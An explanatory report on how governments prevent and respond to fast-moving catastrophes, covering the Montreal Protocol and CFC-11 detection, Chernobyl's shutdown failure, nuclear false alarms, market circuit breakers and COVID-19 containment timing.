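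Verification is under discussion again, as one of seven subjects before a Biological Weapons Convention working group. In August 2026, delegates made progress on a system for reviewing new science but stayed divided over when states may restrict exports of biological materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five days of talks left to finish their recommendations, which a conference will consider in 2027. Governments would still have to adopt and pay for any recommended measures.

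### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Companies used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up.

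The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but companies kept using CFCs for other purposes. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The damage was far worse than anyone had forecast (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*).

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the report of the ozone hole but more than fourteen years after the first warning. The harm accumulated over decades, so a late treaty could still prevent most of it.

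The Montreal Protocol's original terms were modest. Richer countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The protocol's most useful feature for a fast-changing problem was a clause on "adjustments", which lets members tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. They decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a special majority vote. The new limits bind every member six months after formal notice, without ratification by national parliaments.

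Members used the clause almost immediately. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), CFC substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, but it took more than two years to take effect, in January 2019.

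The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying some of their products that contained the gases. A country could not easily attract CFC factories by refusing to join, because members could not buy the CFCs those factories made.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and wanted affordable refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. China and India, which had refused to join without financial help, joined soon afterward. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on a fund budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

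Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances under the protocol. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) cites estimates from the last complete scientific assessment, in 2022, that ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

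A single large ozone hole is weak evidence against those dates. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, but NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to unusual winds around Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-damaging chemicals in the air were still at their 2000 level.

A more serious concern is a gap in the treaty that still lets companies use ozone-depleting gases as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), leaks of these raw materials, together with space debris, could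 delay it by up to a decade.

### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

By 2010, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas widely used to make insulating foam. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, which was best explained by someone making the gas again.

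The extra CFC-11 emissions, about 13,000 metric tons a year, added only about half a part per trillion to the gas's atmospheric concentration each year. Scientists could detect such a small change because they had decades of consistent measurements and because CFC-11 has no natural source that could explain it.

Samples from distant stations showed that a violation had occurred, but not which country was responsible. Researchers then combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with wind records and traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group had separately found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using the gas. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

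Detection took about five years, and the response to the published finding took about one. The delay was tolerable because ozone loss is gradual. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that ten years of such production would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by a few years, mostly because gas trapped in the foam would keep leaking out. Continued emissions of 67,000 metric tons a year would have delayed it by well over a decade.

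CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and mixes around the world, so other countries can sample it without entering the violator's territory. The Soviet biological weapons program left no comparable evidence. Anthrax spores normally stay inside a building. Even when some escaped at Sverdlovsk, the amount was tiny, the affected area was small, and the Soviet government could blame a natural outbreak. A biological weapons program can be extremely dangerous with far less material than the foam makers using CFC-11 released in a day.

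The governments also responded differently. China had joined the protocol, received money from its fund and could admit, at little military risk, that some companies had broken the rules. The Soviet government was running the program itself, and admitting this would have revealed a military secret. Finding a violation is much more useful when the accused government is willing to help end it.

Air sampling has limits as well. Measurements show more HFC-23, another industrial greenhouse gas, than countries report emitting. In response, governments in November 2026 encouraged each other to share data voluntarily and asked for more research, but failed to agree on new monitoring stations, even though much of the Global South has few. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone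 layer's recovery. A violator in a region without nearby stations could be much harder to locate than the Chinese foam makers were.

### Was the ozone treaty too easy to copy?

Skeptics say that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for CFCs already existed and only a few companies made the gases. They are right that there were few producers. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. A small number of governments could therefore regulate most production, and the protocol could take effect once countries responsible for two-thirds of CFC use had joined.

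Only some substitutes for CFCs were available when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Most spray cans had cheap alternatives by the late 1970s, but good replacements for refrigeration and many electronics uses were not yet on the market. DuPont had largely stopped developing substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if there was enough demand. The treaty created that demand. Governments therefore do not need finished substitutes before they agree on limits, though they probably need good reason to think that companies can develop them in time.

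The Montreal Protocol was also easier because CFCs gave no country power over another. American officials estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting its own CFC use even if no other country did, because the cuts would prevent so many cases of skin cancer. By contrast, a country that gave up nuclear weapons alone would be vulnerable to a rival that kept them. So although the protocol is good evidence that states can control a profitable product, it is weak evidence that they can control a decisive weapon.

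The table compares the three agreements using the factors that CNAS identifies, with economic value in place of military value for CFCs.

| | Baruch Plan | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what states would give up | Very high | Low to the United States, higher to the Soviet Union | Moderate, and lower as substitutes improved |
| Clarity of the rule | High: no dangerous national plants | Low: legality depends on purpose | High: limits on tons made and used |
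| Verification | UN ownership and inspection | None | National reports and independent air samples |
| Essential participants | Two superpowers | Two superpowers at first, many more as biology spread | A few large producers, then large developing countries |
| Time to take effect | Never did | Just over five years from Nixon's announcement | Just over three and a half years from the report of the ozone hole |
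| Result | An arms race | A lasting ban with a huge secret violation | Near-complete phase-out |

The Baruch Plan failed even though it had a clear rule and strong verification and needed very few participants, which supports CNAS's view that a weapon's value matters most. The BWC shows why that factor is hard to assess in advance. American officials judged that biological weapons were worth little, but they could not know what Soviet leaders thought. A government that signs an unverified ban is partly betting that its rival shares its opinion of the weapon.

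A government cannot easily change how much a rival wants a weapon, but it can choose what to limit. It should look for an activity that leaves evidence outside the violator's control, as CFC-11 production did in the atmosphere, and start measuring it before an agreement exists. Montzka's team could recognize an abnormal trend in 2018 only because scientists had already been measuring CFC-11 for decades. The treaty should also let members tighten its limits without another ratification, since they may underestimate the danger at first.

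## Preparing for events that leave minutes or seconds

Governments can affect events that unfold in minutes or seconds if they decide how to respond beforehand. Treaties and export controls can make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't help an officer who has six minutes to respond to one. The Slammer worm reached most of its targets before any official could have given a useful order, and a nuclear reactor can run out of control in seconds.

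Governments have four main ways to prepare for events that leave only minutes or seconds to respond. They can slow the process down so that people have time to act, install an automatic stop, or pre-delegate authority so that whoever is on duty may act without calling a superior. They can also require human confirmation, which deliberately delays an action that would be disastrous if taken by mistake.

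Whether to act on an alarm at once depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would cause. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that acting at once would prevent, and C the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(C + H). Suppose shutting down a reactor needlessly costs $1 million and missing a real accident costs $100 billion. Shutting down then makes sense even if only about one alarm in 100,000 is real, so engineers can leave the decision to a machine. Launching nuclear missiles because of a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, so a launch requires far stronger evidence and a human decision.

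### Why people can control a reactor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other atoms. At steady power, each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before. Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from this balance. At a reactivity of 0.001, each generation is about 0.1 percent larger than the last.

Growth of 0.1 percent per generation of neutrons is dangerous if the generations are short enough. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they appear at the moment of fission, and they may last only about 0.0001 second. Power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time equal to the neutron lifetime divided by the reactivity. In this case, that time is 0.1 second. In an example from teaching material by BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, a reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts after ten such periods, or one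 second.

Real reactors respond far more slowly because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come from the radioactive fragments of split atoms, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. Including these delayed neutrons raises the average neutron lifetime to about 0.083 second (0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.8), more than 800 times the prompt figure. Brigham Young University's *Lecture 17 notes* use this simple estimate to show that, at the same reactivity, power takes 83 seconds to grow by a factor of e. More exact calculations give about a minute. Power rises by only about 1 percent in the first second, which leaves time for an operator or a motor to move a control rod.

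This protection disappears if reactivity rises above about 0.0065, because prompt neutrons can then sustain the growth alone. Engineers call such a reactor prompt critical. According to IAEA training material, operators of TRIGA research reactors make them prompt critical on purpose to produce short pulses of power. They can do so safely because the fuel weakens the chain reaction as it heats up, which ends the pulse before any person or machine could.

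American licensing rules require a milder form of this feedback. Criterion 11 of *10 CFR 50 App A*, which the Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1971, requires that a reactor's immediate physical response tend to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. Criterion 20 also requires a protection system that starts a shutdown automatically. Regulators therefore settle the response to a runaway reaction when they license the design, often decades before anyone needs it.

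In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added an optional licensing route that replaces the fixed criteria with performance standards, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Designers who use it must still show how they divide each safety function among people, automatic systems and the reactor's own physics. The new rules suit unusual designs better, but they make safety depend more on how well regulators check each designer's analysis.

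### How Chernobyl's emergency shutdown failed

On April 26, 1986, an operator at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, used the reactor's emergency shutdown system before the reactor exploded. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), by an international group of safety experts, explains why using it probably made the accident worse.

Water cooled the reactor and also absorbed some of its neutrons. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so the chain reaction sped up and produced more heat and steam. Other effects outweighed this one at normal power, but not during the low-power test that night.

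The operators had also withdrawn almost all the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a fully raised rod began to descend, its graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core, so for the first few seconds the shutdown increased reactivity there. The rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully, but the reactor exploded about six or seven seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button.

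Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this fault in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to correct it, but never did. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

Soviet officials at first blamed the operators, partly for disabling safety systems. Operators could bypass automatic shutdowns by connecting wires between terminals. But the IAEA's experts later concluded that the plant's procedures had allowed some of the bypasses, and that the bypasses made that night mattered less than they had first thought. One of the blocked signals would have inserted the same faulty rods, so leaving it active might only have destroyed the reactor sooner. The operators had also switched off the emergency cooling system for about 11 hours, which the experts considered careless but irrelevant to the explosion.

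The experts still criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. But the operators lacked essential information. The computer that calculated how many rods' worth of control remained was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators thought the figure mattered for steering the reactor and did not know that a low value made a runaway reaction more likely. An automatic stop depends on its designers knowing the conditions in which it will have to work, and at Chernobyl the people who had that knowledge failed to act on it.

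### Half an hour of warning

US Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system after a series of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), put the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner and destroy some of the command posts that had to judge the warning.

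The system used two independent kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine, and radars then tracked the missile. When signals were unclear, officers at four command posts compared them in a conference call. From January 1979 through June 1980, they held 147 of these calls about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to a second type of call, which brought in more senior officers, and none led to the third type, which would have included the president.

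One of the four came on November 9, 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. A technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The United States sent up fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but satellites and radars that were working normally had detected nothing. Officers declared the attack false in less than six minutes.

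The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports instead that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown was writing to reassure the president, so the assessment was probably more confused than his memo suggests.

On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip began putting the number 2 where messages from NORAD should have shown zero missiles. Shortly before 2:30 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

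Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognized the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers changed in ways that made no military sense, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Yet the alert continued for about half an hour, roughly the flight time of a real missile. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

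Starting the engines was a good use of pre-delegated authority because bombers on the ground would be easy targets and the crews could switch the engines off again. SAC's controller could not send the bombers to attack, since that decision needed approval from much more senior people. After the June alarms, SAC told its controllers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting the crews.

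The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning center south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that relations with the West were tense, partly because the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones. A satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

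Petrov reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that the United States would begin a war with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, detected nothing.

### Locks and a hotline

In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. This made retaliation more certain but also increased the risk that an officer would start a nuclear war by mistake. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were held by allied forces. With these locks installed, crews needed a code to arm the weapons, so preventing unauthorized use no longer depended entirely on crews obeying the rules.

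The Soviet Union could also benefit from such locks, since a stolen or misused weapon on either side might start a war. But some safety devices are harder to share than others. Hatz describes research finding that sharing complex nuclear safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information while explaining them.

Another safeguard, a direct link between Washington and Moscow, came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the US government took about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries agreed on the link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The "hotline" carried typed messages instead of speech, which gave translators time and reduced the risk of misunderstanding. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, after Israel attacked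 an American ship by mistake, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate.

The hotline worked well for explaining military movements that a rival might misread. It would have been much less useful in the first six minutes of the 1979 false alarm, because a Soviet denial could not have proved that no missiles were coming.

### Sound design or luck?

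After the 1979 alarm, Brown wrote that the warning systems had "worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. By then Brown was more worried, and told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. But Time reports that in the same year he also assured Carter there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer data.

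The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that such errors are common enough that one will eventually occur when officers already have reason to expect an attack. Counting harmless alarms cannot show that the risk is low. Even if 1,000 independent alarms had passed without a launch, the record would still be consistent with a 0.3 percent chance of disaster per alarm, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 100 alarms a year, that would mean about a one-in-four chance of disaster every year. Most alarms were minor, so the real risk was probably far lower.

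The way officers discovered the errors is better evidence. In 1979 and 1980, they compared the false displays with data from sensors that the faults had not affected. Engineers had designed the system to allow this check, which could also work in a crisis. Petrov's judgment depended more on the details of the fault. His best reason for doubting the warning was that it showed so few missiles, and he would not have had that reason if the satellites had reported 500.

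Even so, popular accounts exaggerate how much depended on Petrov. Soviet forces were organized mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and officers at three higher levels would also have reviewed the warning. A wrong report from him would have been dangerous but probably would not have led directly to a launch.

Design therefore explains much of why each alarm ended safely. It was more a matter of luck that no serious fault coincided with a real attack elsewhere or another event that would have made the false warning believable. Better sensors can't entirely remove the risk of such a coincidence. A government can reduce it by ensuring that its forces could survive an attack and respond later, so that its leaders never have to decide within minutes.

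### The five-second pause

Financial markets provide more evidence on automatic stops, because exchanges halt trading fairly often and record every transaction. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. At one point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of large companies was about 9 percent below its previous close.

A large investment fund had programmed a computer to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The computer sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders were also selling, and fewer and fewer were buying.

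At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that this automatic pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Afterward the price steadied and began to rise.

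The pause started exactly at the day's low, but this is weak evidence that it caused the recovery, because a mechanism triggered by extreme prices will often come just before a rebound anyway. The better evidence is that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. The recovery must therefore have come from returning buyers, and the pause had given them time to place orders.

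It did not protect individual stocks, where buyers had also begun to withdraw at about 2:45. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a penny, and exchanges later canceled thousands of trades. The rules at the time provided for a market-wide halt if the Dow fell 10 percent, but it had not fallen that far, and a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks, but other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected the difference had made the crash worse. Traders could send their orders to exchanges that were still open but had fewer buyers. An automatic stop that covers only part of a connected system can shift the danger to the rest of it.

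Regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the May 2010 flash crash. On June 10, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule that made all American exchanges stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. Regulators published the final report on the crash more than three months after that approval.

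The SEC moved quickly because the exchanges proposed the rule and could enforce it with computers they already had. The rule also began as a trial covering only some stocks, so regulators could correct it. They replaced it a few years later with a system that prevents trades outside a moving price band.

### When a halt adds to the panic

The new system worked badly on August 24, 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening and exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading both. With many stocks halted or not yet open, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves against losses. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

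Each halt followed the rules for a single stock or fund, but the designers had paid too little attention to what would happen if hundreds of halts occurred together. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

China had a worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker it introduced on January 4, 2016. The breaker had two thresholds, and the market reached both that day and again on January 7, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including a 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four days of trading.

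The American market-wide breaker, whose rules differed in an important way, halted trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, without a similar collapse.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall | 15 minutes after a 7 percent fall |
| Second halt | None | 15 minutes after a 13 percent fall |
| Market closes for the day | After a 7 percent fall | After a 20 percent fall |
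| Days on which trading stopped | 2 | 4 |
| Most severe result | Closed for the day, twice | First halt only |

When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell until the next day. Anyone who feared this had a reason to sell immediately, which pushed prices toward the second threshold. Economists call this a magnet effect. On January 7 the market reached the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening. The first threshold was also too close to an ordinary bad day in that market, where share prices had fallen by 5 percent or more on several days in 2015.

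The American thresholds left more room, but the halts of March 2020 did not end the sell-off. On March 16 the S&P 500 reached the first threshold as soon as trading opened and finished the day 12 percent lower. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less than a month earlier. A pause can help when prices fall because buyers have not had time to respond, as in 2010, but it cannot remove investors' reasons for selling.

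### Keeping a stop in working order

People who work with an automatic stop may disable it if it interrupts them too often or prevents them from doing what their managers want. People working with an emergency shutdown for AI systems would face the same temptation. After Chernobyl, Soviet authorities prohibited operators from bypassing emergency protection while a reactor was producing power, and introduced a two-key system for the bypass.

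Locks on nuclear weapons may have met similar resistance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that entering a code would not delay a launch. The US Air Force denied that crews had ever used such a code. Whoever is right, installing a lock does not guarantee that the people responsible for it will use it as intended.

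Slow government procurement can also weaken a fast response. Hart and Goldwater found that the military had to buy computers for missile warning under the same rules as computers for payroll. A typical upgrade took five to seven years, and the equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. The NORAD system that produced the false alarms had gone into service in 1979, eleven years after planners conceived it.

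The military could move faster when senior officials treated the need as urgent. After the false alarms, NORAD wanted a site for testing software away from the live warning system. Approval would normally have taken 12 to 18 months but took less than two, and the site began operating in September 1980.

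## Responding once the harm is spreading

If prevention fails and no automatic stop works, a government has to slow the harm while people develop and distribute a countermeasure, such as a vaccine or a software patch. Some threats leave much more time for this than others. Health officials faced a new coronavirus in 2003 and again in 2020, and both times they began by isolating sick people, then tracing and quarantining their contacts. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) killed about 800 people before officials contained it. COVID-19 killed millions, and the virus still circulates.

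### Why isolation worked against SARS

*Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) shows how to predict from two numbers whether isolating the sick will stop an outbreak. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. θ (theta) is the share of those infections that come from people without symptoms, including people who never develop any. If officials isolate everyone the moment symptoms appear, each case still causes R0 × θ new cases, so the outbreak shrinks if that product is below 1.

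For SARS, Fraser and colleagues used an R0 of 2 to 4, based on the Hong Kong outbreak. They estimated that θ was below 11 percent, even under assumptions chosen to make it as high as possible. R0 times θ is therefore below 0.44. SARS patients carried the most virus 5 to 10 days after falling ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them before they became very infectious.

COVID-19 patients were already highly infectious when their symptoms began. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) estimated that each infected person passed the virus to an average of 2.0 others early in the epidemic, and that 62% of transmission did not come directly from people with symptoms. At those rates, each case would still have led to about 1.24 more even if officials had isolated every patient as soon as symptoms appeared,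 so the epidemic would have kept growing.

Real isolation is never perfect. If it prevents a fraction e of the infections that sick people would otherwise cause, each case leads to R0 × (1 − e + eθ) new ones. The table applies this formula to three diseases.

| Disease | R0 | θ | New cases per case, perfect isolation | 90 percent effective | 75 percent effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, worst case | 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
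| Smallpox, worst case | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| COVID-19, central estimate | 2.0 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.43 |

COVID-19 had a lower R0 than the worst case for SARS but was harder to stop by isolation. Isolation alone would not stop smallpox either, although Fraser and colleagues calculated that adding effective contact tracing could.

The COVID-19 result in the table is less secure than it looks. Ferretti and colleagues assumed that a tenth of infections came from contaminated surroundings and counted these in θ. Without them, the product of R0 and θ is only about 1.06. But that uses an R0 of 2.0, which was a low estimate; later figures were mostly around 2.5 or higher. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* (Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues, 2021) used a separate model and attributed 59 percent of transmission to people without symptoms, which gives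 a product of about 1.5 with an R0 of 2.5.

SARS was also probably harder to control than the test implies. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS*, an earlier analysis of three outbreaks, found that even with perfect isolation, a quarter of the plausible estimates of the reproduction number stayed above 1. Officials did more than isolate the sick. According to *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, Singapore saw its first cases in late February 2003. From March 22 it quarantined people at home and closed a market, and it still succeeded despite starting these strict measures about a month late.

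Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, consider R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb but point out that "under control" can mean eliminating a disease, stopping its growth, or only keeping severe cases at a level hospitals can manage. Health workers eliminated SARS, but most countries eventually settled for keeping severe COVID-19 cases manageable, after vaccines had made the disease less dangerous. Thompson and colleagues also note that widespread testing can make an outbreak easier to control when many infectious people have no symptoms, because officials can find and isolate them.

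### Testing in South Korea and the United States

In 2015, a returning traveler brought MERS, a coronavirus, into South Korea. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and laboratories had too few approved tests. The country then changed its law so that regulators could temporarily approve unlicensed tests in an emergency.

On January 27, 2020, when South Korea had four known COVID-19 cases, health officials called in more than 20 companies, asked them to develop tests and promised quick approval. Regulators approved the first test on February 4. By early March several companies were supplying tests, and laboratories were running more than 10,000 a day.

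The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first case on January 20 and authorized their first test on February 4. But the United States relied on a single test design, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When state laboratories tried the CDC's kits, many got positive results from samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later found that one component was contaminated and another was badly designed.

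Hospitals and universities could have filled the gap with their own tests, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use them. The FDA authorized the CDC test on February 4 but did not relax this requirement until February 29. If infections were doubling every five days, as Ferretti and colleagues estimated for early 2020 in China, they would have grown 32-fold in those 25 days. Emergency powers sped up testing in South Korea but initially slowed it in the United States, because American officials had not arranged for other suppliers to start quickly.

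South Korea recorded fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and never ordered the whole country to stay at home. Testing was only part of the reason. Investigators could use phone and payment records to trace contacts, under powers that also dated from the MERS outbreak, and most people wore masks. The first large outbreak was centered on one church, which gave investigators a list of people to test. The comparison is good evidence that early testing helps, but it can't show how many deaths testing alone prevented.

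### The cost of a week's delay

Britain also had too few tests. As a result, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, decision-makers did not realize how widely the virus was spreading. By March 13, 2020, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. On March 16 the government advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if ill, and on March 23 it ordered a lockdown. In November 2025 the Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020.

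The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modelled the epidemic in each of England's seven health service regions and fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys. Moving the simulated lockdown a week earlier reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent range of 15,900 to 38,400, while moving it a week later raised them to 132,800.

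These results are plausible given how fast the epidemic was growing. Infections that double every five days grow 2.6-fold in a week, and in the model, a week's delay raises deaths to 2.7 times the actual toll. But an earlier lockdown might only have postponed some of the spring deaths. Knock and colleagues warn that it could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also acted earlier in the autumn.

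In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, criticized how the Inquiry had presented the figure. The Inquiry's executive summary said that modeling had "established" the reduction, which overstated the certainty of the result. The regulator also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modelers, that the simulation had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier. In the Inquiry's published reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive but defended the Inquiry's conclusion about timing, which also rested on other evidence.

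Other models also found that acting a week earlier would have prevented many deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculated that moving England's measures forward by a week would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by June 1, 2020, and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. In 2020, Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University combined US county records of cases and deaths with data on people's movements. They estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented more than 30,000 deaths in the United States, about half of those reported by early May. All three models assume that the measures would have worked as well a week earlier, but people might have been less willing to stay at home when fewer had died.

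*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fall in cases after a lockdown does not prove that the lockdown caused it, because governments order lockdowns when cases are rising and every wave eventually falls. Deaths typically come about three weeks after infection, so Simon Wood worked backward from the dates of deaths and calculated that new infections in the UK had peaked well before the March 23 lockdown. Knock and colleagues disagree, finding that only national lockdowns consistently made the epidemic shrink. The lockdown came only a week after the earlier measures, which makes their effects hard to separate.

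Wood and colleagues also object that epidemic models treated people as too alike. The most sociable and susceptible people tend to catch a virus first, so spread slows sooner than it would if everyone faced the same risk. With an R0 of 3, their formula implies that an unchecked epidemic would infect about 88 percent of people if they varied as little as in British government advisers' models, but about 51 percent if they varied as much as a published estimate for England and Scotland. This objection is serious for forecasts of an unchecked epidemic, but it matters less for the estimate of 23,000 deaths, because most people had not caught the virus by the end of the first wave.

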